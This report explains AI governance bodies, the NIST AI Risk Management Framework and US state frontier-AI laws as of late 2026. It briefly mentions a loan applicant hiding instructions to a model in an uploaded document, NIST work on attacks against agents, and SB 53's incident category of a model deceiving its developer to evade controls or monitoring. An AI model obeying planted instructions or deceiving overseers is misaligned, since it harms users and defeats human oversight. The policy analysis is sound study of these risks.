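# AI governance bodies and standards-setters: what they do, and what they offer as models for regulating AI developers

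## What AI governance bodies do and the kinds of rule they issue

AI governance bodies are public agencies and standards organisations that tell companies how to manage the risks of artificial intelligence, or that check what the companies have done. The United States has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. NIST houses a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models but has no regulatory power. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Committees write the technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization and the International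 Electrotechnical Commission (together ISO/IEC) run the worldwide committees, and CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations for general and for electrotechnical standards, run the European ones.

In 2026 several groups proposed new bodies to govern frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. One idea is an industry-funded regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. Another is for governments to certify AI models much as they certify aircraft. Existing bodies already do parts of what the proposals call for, so their record is some guide to what would work. Which of them should a new body resemble?

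### Founding dates and a change of name

- 1901: the US Congress creates the National Bureau of Standards, which becomes NIST in 1988.
- 1906: the IEC forms in London. ISO follows in 1947, and in 2017 the two set up a joint committee on AI.
- 1961: CEN forms. CENELEC follows in 1973, and their joint AI committee in 2021.
- November 2023: the British government launches its AI Safety Institute, and the US government announces an institute of the same name inside NIST.
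- January 2024: the European Commission decides to create the AI Office.
- February 2025: the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US institute becomes CAISI.
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Within about four months in 2025, both governments took the word "safety" out of the names of their testing bodies. The American change came with the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, whose title describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

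The 2026 change, by contrast, came from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), it covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change statutes. NIST cites the order at the top of its topic page, *Super intelligence*, as the reason for its new vocabulary. By late October the trade press had also adopted the centre's new name, as in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

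So far, the order has changed only the term. It gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that US law already gave "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, which would include a spam filter. The new term can mislead readers, because AI companies mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human minds, and a NIST document about "SI systems" need not be about such a system. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress. Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

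### Five activities

Publishing guidance is the easiest of the five things these bodies do, because an agency can do it alone, without any company's agreement. Most of NIST's work on AI risk has been guidance, including its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI.

Technical standards take longer to agree because they need consent. Experts from companies, governments and other groups negotiate a text until they reach consensus, which ISO and the IEC define as general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. This definition allows a standard to pass even if some members are unhappy with it, but it also gives a determined industry bloc considerable influence over the text.

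Testing means running a model to find out what it can do. NIST announced that CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Anybody can download the files of this open-weight model, so CAISI could test it without asking the Chinese company that made it. To test unreleased models on a company's own servers, CAISI relies on agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that sets out the centre's tasks, describes these agreements as voluntary and directs the tests towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Other parts of NIST also test models. In July 2026 the agency announced an AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

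A supervisor has a continuing right to question a company, see its documents and demand changes. A tester learns about one model at one moment, but a supervisor can return the next month and ask what the company did about the test result. Some supervisors can also punish breaches, usually with fines, while others must leave that to a court or another authority.

| Body | Publishes guidance | Agrees technical standards | Tests models | Supervises companies | Punishes breaches |
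|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes | Helps committees | Yes | No | No |
| CAISI | Yes | Helps committees | Yes | No | No |
| UK AISI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI Office | Yes | Commission requests them | Has the power to | Yes | Commission can fine |
| ISO/IEC | In some documents | Yes | No | No | No |
| CEN-CENELEC | In some documents | Yes | No | No | No |

The two right-hand columns are nearly empty. Of the six bodies, only the AI Office can make a frontier developer act against its will. The committees do not check whether anyone follows their standards. A company that wants a certificate showing that it follows them pays a private certification firm for an audit.

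CAISI also has a duty that fits none of the columns. NIST says the centre represents US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore tests American models for dangerous abilities and also advocates for the companies that make them. Nothing on NIST's page suggests that this has softened any test, but anyone who wants to copy CAISI would have to decide whether to include the advocacy.

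### One duty in four instruments

These bodies and the legislatures behind them issue rules in several forms, and the same duty looks very different in each. Suppose a company has trained a model that writes software well, and the public has an interest in knowing before release whether the model would help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

A framework is a voluntary guide to managing risk that sets out outcomes and leaves the methods to the company using it. One outcome might be that the company understands how people could misuse its model and keeps a record of how it found out. The company decides what counts as misuse, which tests to run and what result would delay the release. It could hire professional hackers to test the model for three months, or have an employee type questions into it for an afternoon, and in both cases say that it had followed the framework.

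Voluntary guidance can be much more specific than that. On 24 November 2026 CAISI asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure "uplift", the extra help that a model gives its users. In a typical uplift study, researchers set two groups the same task, give the model to one group and only ordinary tools to the other, and compare the results. This comparison is close to the right one for the hospital example, since a model that explains hacking fluently may still add little to what a search engine offers. NIST says comments are open until 22 February 2027. Developers will be able to ignore the final version without breaking any law.

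A consensus standard is a technical document that committees of experts from industry, government and other groups have agreed on. By ISO/IEC convention, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A committee might write that the developer shall test the version it intends to release, shall give it the software tools that a real attacker would have, shall attempt each task at least ten times and shall keep the logs. An auditor could check every item, but someone has to justify the number ten, and a number that was sensible when the committee chose it may be a poor one by the time the standard is published.

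Under European law, a standard counts as a harmonised standard once the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume they meet the matching legal duty until someone shows otherwise.

Industry and others help draft a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they meet existing legal duties. The EU's July 2025 code for general-purpose AI covers the hospital case fairly directly. Providers of the most capable models who sign it commit to assess whether a model could assist cyberattacks, among other dangers, and to report their findings to the AI Office. A provider that refuses to sign still has the legal duty and must find its own way to show that it complies.

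A regulation is law, and breaking it has legal consequences. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the EU's 2024 regulation as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Some of its duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could come from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The article that creates this duty contains no list of hacking tasks and no pass mark. The regulation has the most legal force but is rather vague, so a company that wants to know what to do in practice has to turn to the code or, once they exist, the standards.

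### From voluntary to binding

Most rules for frontier developers fall somewhere between voluntary and binding. NIST's guidelines are at the voluntary end. Government requests are slightly closer to binding, because companies don't want to disappoint the people making them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, technology executives went to the White House and signed what Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, described as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Companies will find a commitment they signed in public harder to abandon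 than a guideline, even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

Government purchasing also gives voluntary rules more force. NIST has announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it. Developers don't have to sell to the government, but those that want to will care a good deal about how their models do in the tests.

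Harmonised standards and codes of practice come next. Both are optional, but each is backed by a legal duty, so companies can choose only how to comply. Outright bans are at the binding end. The European Commission lists nine practices that the AI Act prohibits, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. Alongside the law, the Commission's AI Pact invites companies to start meeting the Act's main obligations voluntarily.

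Legal force alone does not determine how much a rule changes behaviour. A binding duty that nobody has the staff to check may have less effect than a voluntary test that a large customer insists on.

### Developers and deployers

A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts it to use. A bank that pays for access to a model and builds a customer-service chatbot on it is a deployer. The bank can test how the chatbot answers questions about mortgages, restrict what customers may ask and switch it off. It usually cannot see what data went into the model or retrain it, and it has no say in whether the model is released. The developer controls all of this, and may not know that the bank exists. Many frontier developers are also deployers, since they run their own chatbots.

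The distinction matters because most of the older guidance on AI was written with deployers like the bank in mind. It typically addresses harms that arise from a particular use, such as unfair loan decisions or a faulty medical device. Large parts of the AI Act take the same approach. The uses that the European Commission lists as high-risk include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, and a company can train a very powerful model without doing any of these. By contrast, a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is present before any customer signs up, and deployers cannot remove it, however careful they are.

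Rules for developers therefore need their own criterion for whom they cover, and lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26, so a model can be covered by the European rule but not the Californian one.

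NIST has begun to treat developers as a separate audience, though late. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants on AI incidents, from attacks on AI systems to harms the systems cause. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings, came out that November, nearly four years after the agency published the AI RMF. It distinguishes model developers, deployers and users, and lists under future work new resources to help developers prepare for incidents. CAISI also addressed developers' work that autumn, in a document on key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, when a model may not yet have any deployers.

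## Voluntary frameworks: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Congress decided that the AI RMF would be voluntary before NIST began drafting it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, enacted as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, directed NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST itself chose early on to leave out fixed tests and pass marks. An appendix to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" among the aims NIST had when work began.

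### From mandate to final text

NIST develops guidance by asking the public for views, drafting, and asking again. In late July 2021 it published a request for information, a notice that invites anyone to answer a set of questions, and later moved the deadline to 15 September (NIST, 2021). A first workshop followed on 19–21 October. In December NIST issued a concept paper, a short outline of what the framework might contain, and took comments on it until 25 January 2022 (NIST, 2021).

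NIST published the first full draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on 17 March 2022, with some sections still missing. It held a second workshop at the end of that month and took comments until 29 April. On 18 August it published a second draft and asked for comments on a draft of the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for reaching each outcome. FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* reported that the second draft had clearer outcomes, a new section on who the framework is for, and an explanation of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software.

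After a third workshop, NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, about eighteen months after the first notice. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the process as "consensus-driven", which is true only in a loose sense. Anybody could comment, and NIST published the comments, but NIST controlled the drafting throughout, and no company or campaign group could block the text as a group of members can on a standards committee.

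### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The first half of the framework describes what a trustworthy AI system is like. It has seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is for, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
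- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability come first because NIST treats them as a necessary condition for the other characteristics. The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate. Analysts can measure such a conflict, but NIST warns that their analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The organisation has to make that decision according to its own values and circumstances.

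The second half, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions, which are divided into 19 categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly states an outcome.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Prepare the organisation to manage risk | Policies and procedures; accountability and training; workforce diversity and inclusion; a culture that considers risk; engagement with outsiders; third-party software and data | 19 |
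| Map | Understand the system and its setting | Context; type of system; capabilities, benefits and costs; risks and benefits of components; impacts on people | 18 |
| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Methods and metrics; evaluation for the seven characteristics; tracking over time; feedback on whether the measurements work | 22 |
| Manage | Act on what the tests show | Priorities and responses; strategies to increase benefits and reduce harms; third-party risks; response, recovery and communication | 13 |

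A typical subcategory, in Map, reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST says the Core is not a checklist. Organisations may apply all 72 subcategories or pick a few.

### A bank's loan assistant

Suppose a mid-sized bank wants an AI assistant for loan applications. The assistant runs on a model that the bank rents from a developer. It chats with applicants, reads their payslips and tax returns, and recommends whether to approve each loan. A loan officer then accepts or overrules the recommendation. The figures that follow are invented.

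Under Govern, the bank lists the laws that apply, fair-lending law above all, and names an executive who takes responsibility for the system. It trains the loan officers and adds the assistant to an inventory of its AI systems. Because the model belongs to another company, the bank also needs a plan in case that company's service fails. This work produces a policy, a chart of who does what, training records and an inventory entry. NIST lets the bank decide how often to review the policy and how much to spend on the work.

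In Map, the bank first states what the assistant is for and the limits of its knowledge. The bank might limit it to personal loans below $50,000. Staff then list what could go wrong and estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be. The assistant might misread the income of self-employed people or make up a reason for a refusal. An applicant might hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document. The bank also writes down its risk tolerance, such as one misread income per 100 applications. Another bank could choose one in 20 and follow the framework just as well. By the end of Map, the bank should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

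For Measure, the bank runs the assistant on 2,000 old applications. It misreads the income in 16 of them (0.8%), which is within the tolerance. Fairness is harder to assess because two recognised measures give different results. The assistant recommends approval for 62% of applicants in one ethnic group and 55% in another, a gap of seven percentage points. Among people who repaid their loans, it wrongly recommends refusing 9% of the first group and 10% of the second, a gap of one point. The matching subcategory requires only that the bank evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, so a bank that reported only the one-point gap could satisfy it. The bank should also record which risks it cannot measure and involve assessors who did not do the front-line development, though they may be its own employees.

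Under Manage, the bank decides what to do about the results. NIST's examples of responses are mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. The bank might stop the assistant from recommending refusals, so that a person handles every doubtful case from the start, or it might accept the seven-point gap and write a memo explaining why. Either way, it documents the risk that remains, makes sure somebody can switch the assistant off, and checks the system again whenever the developer updates the model. Applicants need a way to appeal, and the bank needs a plan for telling them about errors.

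The bank now has a thick file, but a careless bank could produce one about as thick. Nobody at NIST will read it, because the agency neither collects such files nor certifies those who keep them. The file is still useful if a bank examiner or a court later wants to know why the bank accepted that gap, because it contains a dated document with an executive's name on it.

### Profiles

A profile adapts the functions to a particular setting. The bank could write a "current profile" recording that it tests the assistant for bias once a year, and a "target profile" recording that it wants to do so every quarter. It could then plan its work from the difference between the two. NIST also writes profiles for whole industries or technologies, so each organisation doesn't have to start with 72 general statements.

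NIST published the best known of them, the Generative AI Profile, on 26 July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images or other content, in any sector. *NIST: Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)*, a summary from an organisation that submitted comments to NIST, counts more than 200 suggested actions. An anonymous summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's 12 risks, which include confabulation (confident false statements), breaches of data privacy, harmful bias and threats to information security. The invented reason for a refusal in the bank example is a confabulation. The list also includes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a risk that matters much less to a bank than to the company that trained its model. Its inclusion brought the AI RMF closer to concerns about frontier models than the 2023 text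 had been.

The draft Cyber AI Profile belongs to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not its AI Risk Management Framework. The National Law Review dates the preliminary draft to 16 December 2025 and the end of its comment period to 30 January 2026. The draft has three parts, which NIST (2026) labelled in a March presentation: protecting an organisation's AI systems ("secure"), resisting attacks that use AI ("thwart") and using AI for defence ("defend"). Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the outcomes are flexible enough for organisations with new or mature security programmes. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, which uses the new terminology, now gives the status as "reviewing comments". A fuller public draft is due to follow.

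NIST is also preparing more specific security guidance in the form of "overlays", which are selections from its existing catalogue of security controls, adjusted for a particular technology. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that NIST official Pillitteri expected a draft overlay for predictive AI that summer and one for AI agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027. She attributed the sequence of drafts to the administration's wish for speed, saying NIST wants to publish something while companies are already adopting the technology.

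For critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, NIST has so far released only a concept note. The note, released on 7 April 2026, announces a profile that will point operators towards specific practices for managing risk when they use AI. Until then, operators who want such practices have to work them out from the framework's general text.

### Agents and the consortium

AI agents plan and carry out tasks in many steps without a person approving each one. They came into wide use after NIST had finished the AI RMF. In a keynote for a summit of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Schlenoff said that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February 2026 and that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

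NIST's work on agents has mostly been groundwork for such standards. A request for information about agent security drew around 400 submissions, and the agency held a workshop to classify the ways agents use tools. In November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy gives the writers of later standards a shared name for each kind of attack. Without shared names, two companies could report the same break-in as two different things.

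Outside organisations take part in NIST's AI work through a consortium that NIST announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It brought together more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader remit, with more emphasis on innovation, adoption and the use of American AI. FedScoop described the change as part of a wider shift in the Trump administration's approach, along with the removal of "safety" from CAISI's name the year before.

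Some of the safety work continued under the new name. NIST restarted the old consortium's task group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups is working with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on flaws in language models such as leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. The other four deal with methods for evaluating AI, the annotation of data about risks, templates for documenting models, and "zero drafts", which are thorough first versions of standards that NIST gives to standards organisations as a starting point for their committees. In July 2026, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) reported the first zero draft, which covers what developers should tell the public about their models and data.

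Members sign a research agreement with NIST. According to NIST, organisations from outside the United States may apply, and the agency screens every applicant. It admits those with relevant technical skills in the order it receives their completed letters. This rule is simple, but it does not balance AI companies against universities or consumer groups.

### The unfinished revision

NIST planned from the start to revise the framework, with a formal review no later than 2028. The White House brought the revision forward in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, where it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change. The opening page of the online version, NIST's *Executive Summary*, carries a notice about the instruction.

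The instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change should have required few edits to the 2023 framework. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not occur in it. Diversity appears most plainly in the third category of Govern, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and in a Map subcategory about demographically diverse teams. The closest match for climate is a Measure subcategory on the environmental impact of training models. The Generative AI Profile would need more changes if NIST applies the instruction to it, because "environmental impacts" and "information integrity" are two of its 12 risks. It is less clear whether the instruction covers the framework's passages on fairness. Whatever NIST changes, a bank would still have a duty not to discriminate, because that duty comes from lending law.

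More than sixteen months later, NIST has not published a new version. The January 2023 text is still current, with a warning that parts of it will be removed. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised AI RMF under "Looking Ahead". The framework's home page says that version 1.0 "is being revised", and there is a similar notice on the Roadmap, a companion document on future work. NIST updated its topic page on 30 September 2026 with the new "super intelligence" vocabulary, but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

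The delay leaves companies that built their procedures around version 1.0 unsure which outcomes will remain and whether NIST will add anything about agents or frontier models. The episode also shows how vulnerable guidance is to political change when it comes from an agency under a president's direction, since a White House policy document was enough to order changes to a framework that Congress had required.

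### Uptake and effect

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the organisations that use the AI RMF. Even a proper survey would have trouble producing one, because NIST lets organisations pick whichever subcategories suit them, which makes it hard to define "using" the framework. One company might work through all 72 subcategories every quarter, while another might once have copied the list of seven characteristics into a policy, and both could truthfully say they use it. To get a useful answer, researchers would have to ask companies which outcomes they pursue and see some of the documents.

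Interest in NIST's work is easier to show than its effects. According to NIST's March 2026 presentation, the consortium had more than 290 organisations, and over 1,700 people registered for a single webinar on AI standards. NIST also links to translations of the framework and lists examples of organisations building on it. These figures are evidence that people pay attention to NIST, which is necessary for any effect, but not that anyone's AI system became safer. Some laws also refer to the AI RMF, so companies have a reason to cite it whether or not it works.

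In the 2023 framework, NIST promised to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including by finding ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems, and to share the results broadly. The framework's home page links to the Playbook, the Roadmap and examples of use, but lists no such evaluation. There also appears to be no controlled study of the framework's effects, such as a comparison of failures at companies before and after they adopted it, or between adopters and similar companies that did not.

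The same chapter lists nine benefits that users can expect, including better documentation, clearer procedures for deciding whether to deploy a system, and a stronger culture of managing risk. All nine concern how an organisation works rather than how many people are harmed. The idea that better procedures lead to less harm is reasonable, but it remains an assumption. NIST makes only modest claims about incentives. It says that organisations need accountability and commitment from senior managers, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

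### The missing thresholds

In the loan example, the bank supplied every number that mattered. NIST intended this. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and where no established guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The obvious objection is that companies can always choose a tolerance they will meet.

One passage comes close to setting a limit, saying that when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. This would seem to apply to a frontier developer whose tests showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. But the developer decides whether the risk is unacceptable and when it has managed the risk well enough to resume, and the framework doesn't tie these decisions to any particular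 test result.

Frontier developers face a further difficulty in the Map function, which starts from a system's purpose and users. The bank can describe both briefly, but the company that trained the model has customers in every industry and cannot foresee most of their uses. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems. It also conceded that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where the difficulties of setting a risk tolerance remain unresolved. Those difficulties clearly remain unresolved for frontier AI.

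In NIST's defence, a stricter document might have reached far fewer people. The AI RMF is for hospitals, banks, small software companies and government departments, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. NIST also published version 1.0 two months after the release of ChatGPT, and any numerical threshold based on the models of 2022 would be useless now. Because the four functions are so general, NIST could add a profile on generative AI eighteen months later without rewriting them. It has put technical detail into separate documents, such as draft practices for automated evaluations and a framework for evaluating AI systems, on which it took comments until October 2026. These documents help a company measure a risk properly, but the company still decides how much risk is too much.

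This defence works well for the bank. NIST tells organisations to follow the risk limits that already exist in their sector, and banking has plenty, along with examiners who enforce them, so the framework doesn't need to set its own. A frontier developer in the United States has no comparable rules to follow, so it has no such limits unless it sets them itself. Anyone adapting the AI RMF for these companies could keep most of the 72 outcomes as they are, but would have to add risk limits and have someone other than the developer set them.

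## How voluntary guidance acquires legal force

NIST cannot punish anyone for ignoring the AI RMF, but legislatures, government buyers and courts can attach legal consequences to it without any change to its text. A statute can give a defence to companies that follow the framework, or require companies to explain publicly how they use documents like it. A government buyer can write it into a contract. After an accident, a court can consider it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

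### Texas's defence, and the one Colorado repealed

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids companies to build or deploy AI systems for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. The state's attorney general enforces it. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant is not liable if it discovers its violation through a complaint, through testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through "an internal review process" also protects the defendant, but only if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk, which would presumably include the AI RMF itself.

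Under the clause, complying with the profile helps a company only if it has also found the violation through its own review. A company that finds the violation by testing doesn't need to follow a framework. The clause is therefore narrower than the summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which described it as a safe harbour for any defendant that substantially complies with the profile.

The Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so if NIST rewrites the profile on White House instructions, the defence changes without a vote in the Texas legislature.

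Few companies may ever need the defence. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation and documents the fix in that time. The main bans on private companies also require intent, so a company would rarely violate them by accident. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one that it could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The bank with the loan assistant is even less likely to need the defence, because Texas treats federally insured banks that obey banking law as complying with its ban on discrimination.

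Colorado planned to give the AI RMF a larger role. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to run risk-management programmes aligned with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to LawFuel. Aligning with either would also have given them a legal defence, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). The Act never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

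Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the affirmative defences among the parts of the old law that legislators removed. In place of the defences, companies get 60 days to correct a violation, according to Byte Back (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, so in late 2026 the Texas clause is in force and Colorado has no equivalent.

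### California's duty to explain

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies to describe how they use standards but doesn't specify which ones to use. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that have trained a model above the state's computing threshold and, with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of them to publish a "frontier AI framework". This is the company's own safety plan, unlike the AI RMF, which NIST wrote for everyone.

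The plan must cover ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model internally. The first topic is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could therefore adopt much of the AI RMF, or describe a very limited use of it.

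A developer must do whatever it writes in its plan. Suppose a company commits in its plan to follow CAISI's advice on measuring uplift before every release, then skips the tests once to meet a deadline. CAISI could do nothing, but California's attorney general could sue the company for breaking its own plan and seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. That maximum is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, though it applies to each violation.

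Developers must review their plans at least once a year. They can also change them, and even drop commitments, because the law sets no minimum standard for the plans, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations.

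### Incident reports

SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

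Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of several specified ways
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed
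- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), objects that such a law tells governments mostly about disasters they would have heard of anyway. It also argues that reports are meant to produce information, but under this law a company must already know a good deal before it can tell whether it has to report.

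SB 53 gives federal guidance another way to become binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose standards for reporting incidents are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. From that point, failing to meet the document's standards violates California law, even if the federal agency wrote it only as advice.

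### New York's RAISE Act and its office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's SB 53, including the requirements that developers publish a safety plan and describe how they use standards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended, final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out how it differs from SB 53.

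| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
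| Yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

New York's new office matters more than the shorter deadline because it may issue regulations, including further reporting requirements, and so could ask for more detail after an incident without waiting for the legislature. Large developers must file a statement with the office that, if the developer is privately held, names everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file. As in California, the attorney general brings the main enforcement cases, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

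The new office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It has since opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January. In November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, with the same definition of a critical safety incident.

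### Reports and enforcement so far

New York's requirements do not take effect until January. California's law, SB 53, has been in force for eleven months, but the public still knows little about its results. The Office of Emergency Services runs a portal for reports, but these are exempt from public-records requests, and the first annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information is not due until 2027. No penalty under the law appears to have become public.

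The first prominent allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety plan required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the accusation. The case shows how SB 53 is supposed to work, since the group could check the release against OpenAI's published plan. It also shows that developers expose themselves to such accusations by making specific promises.

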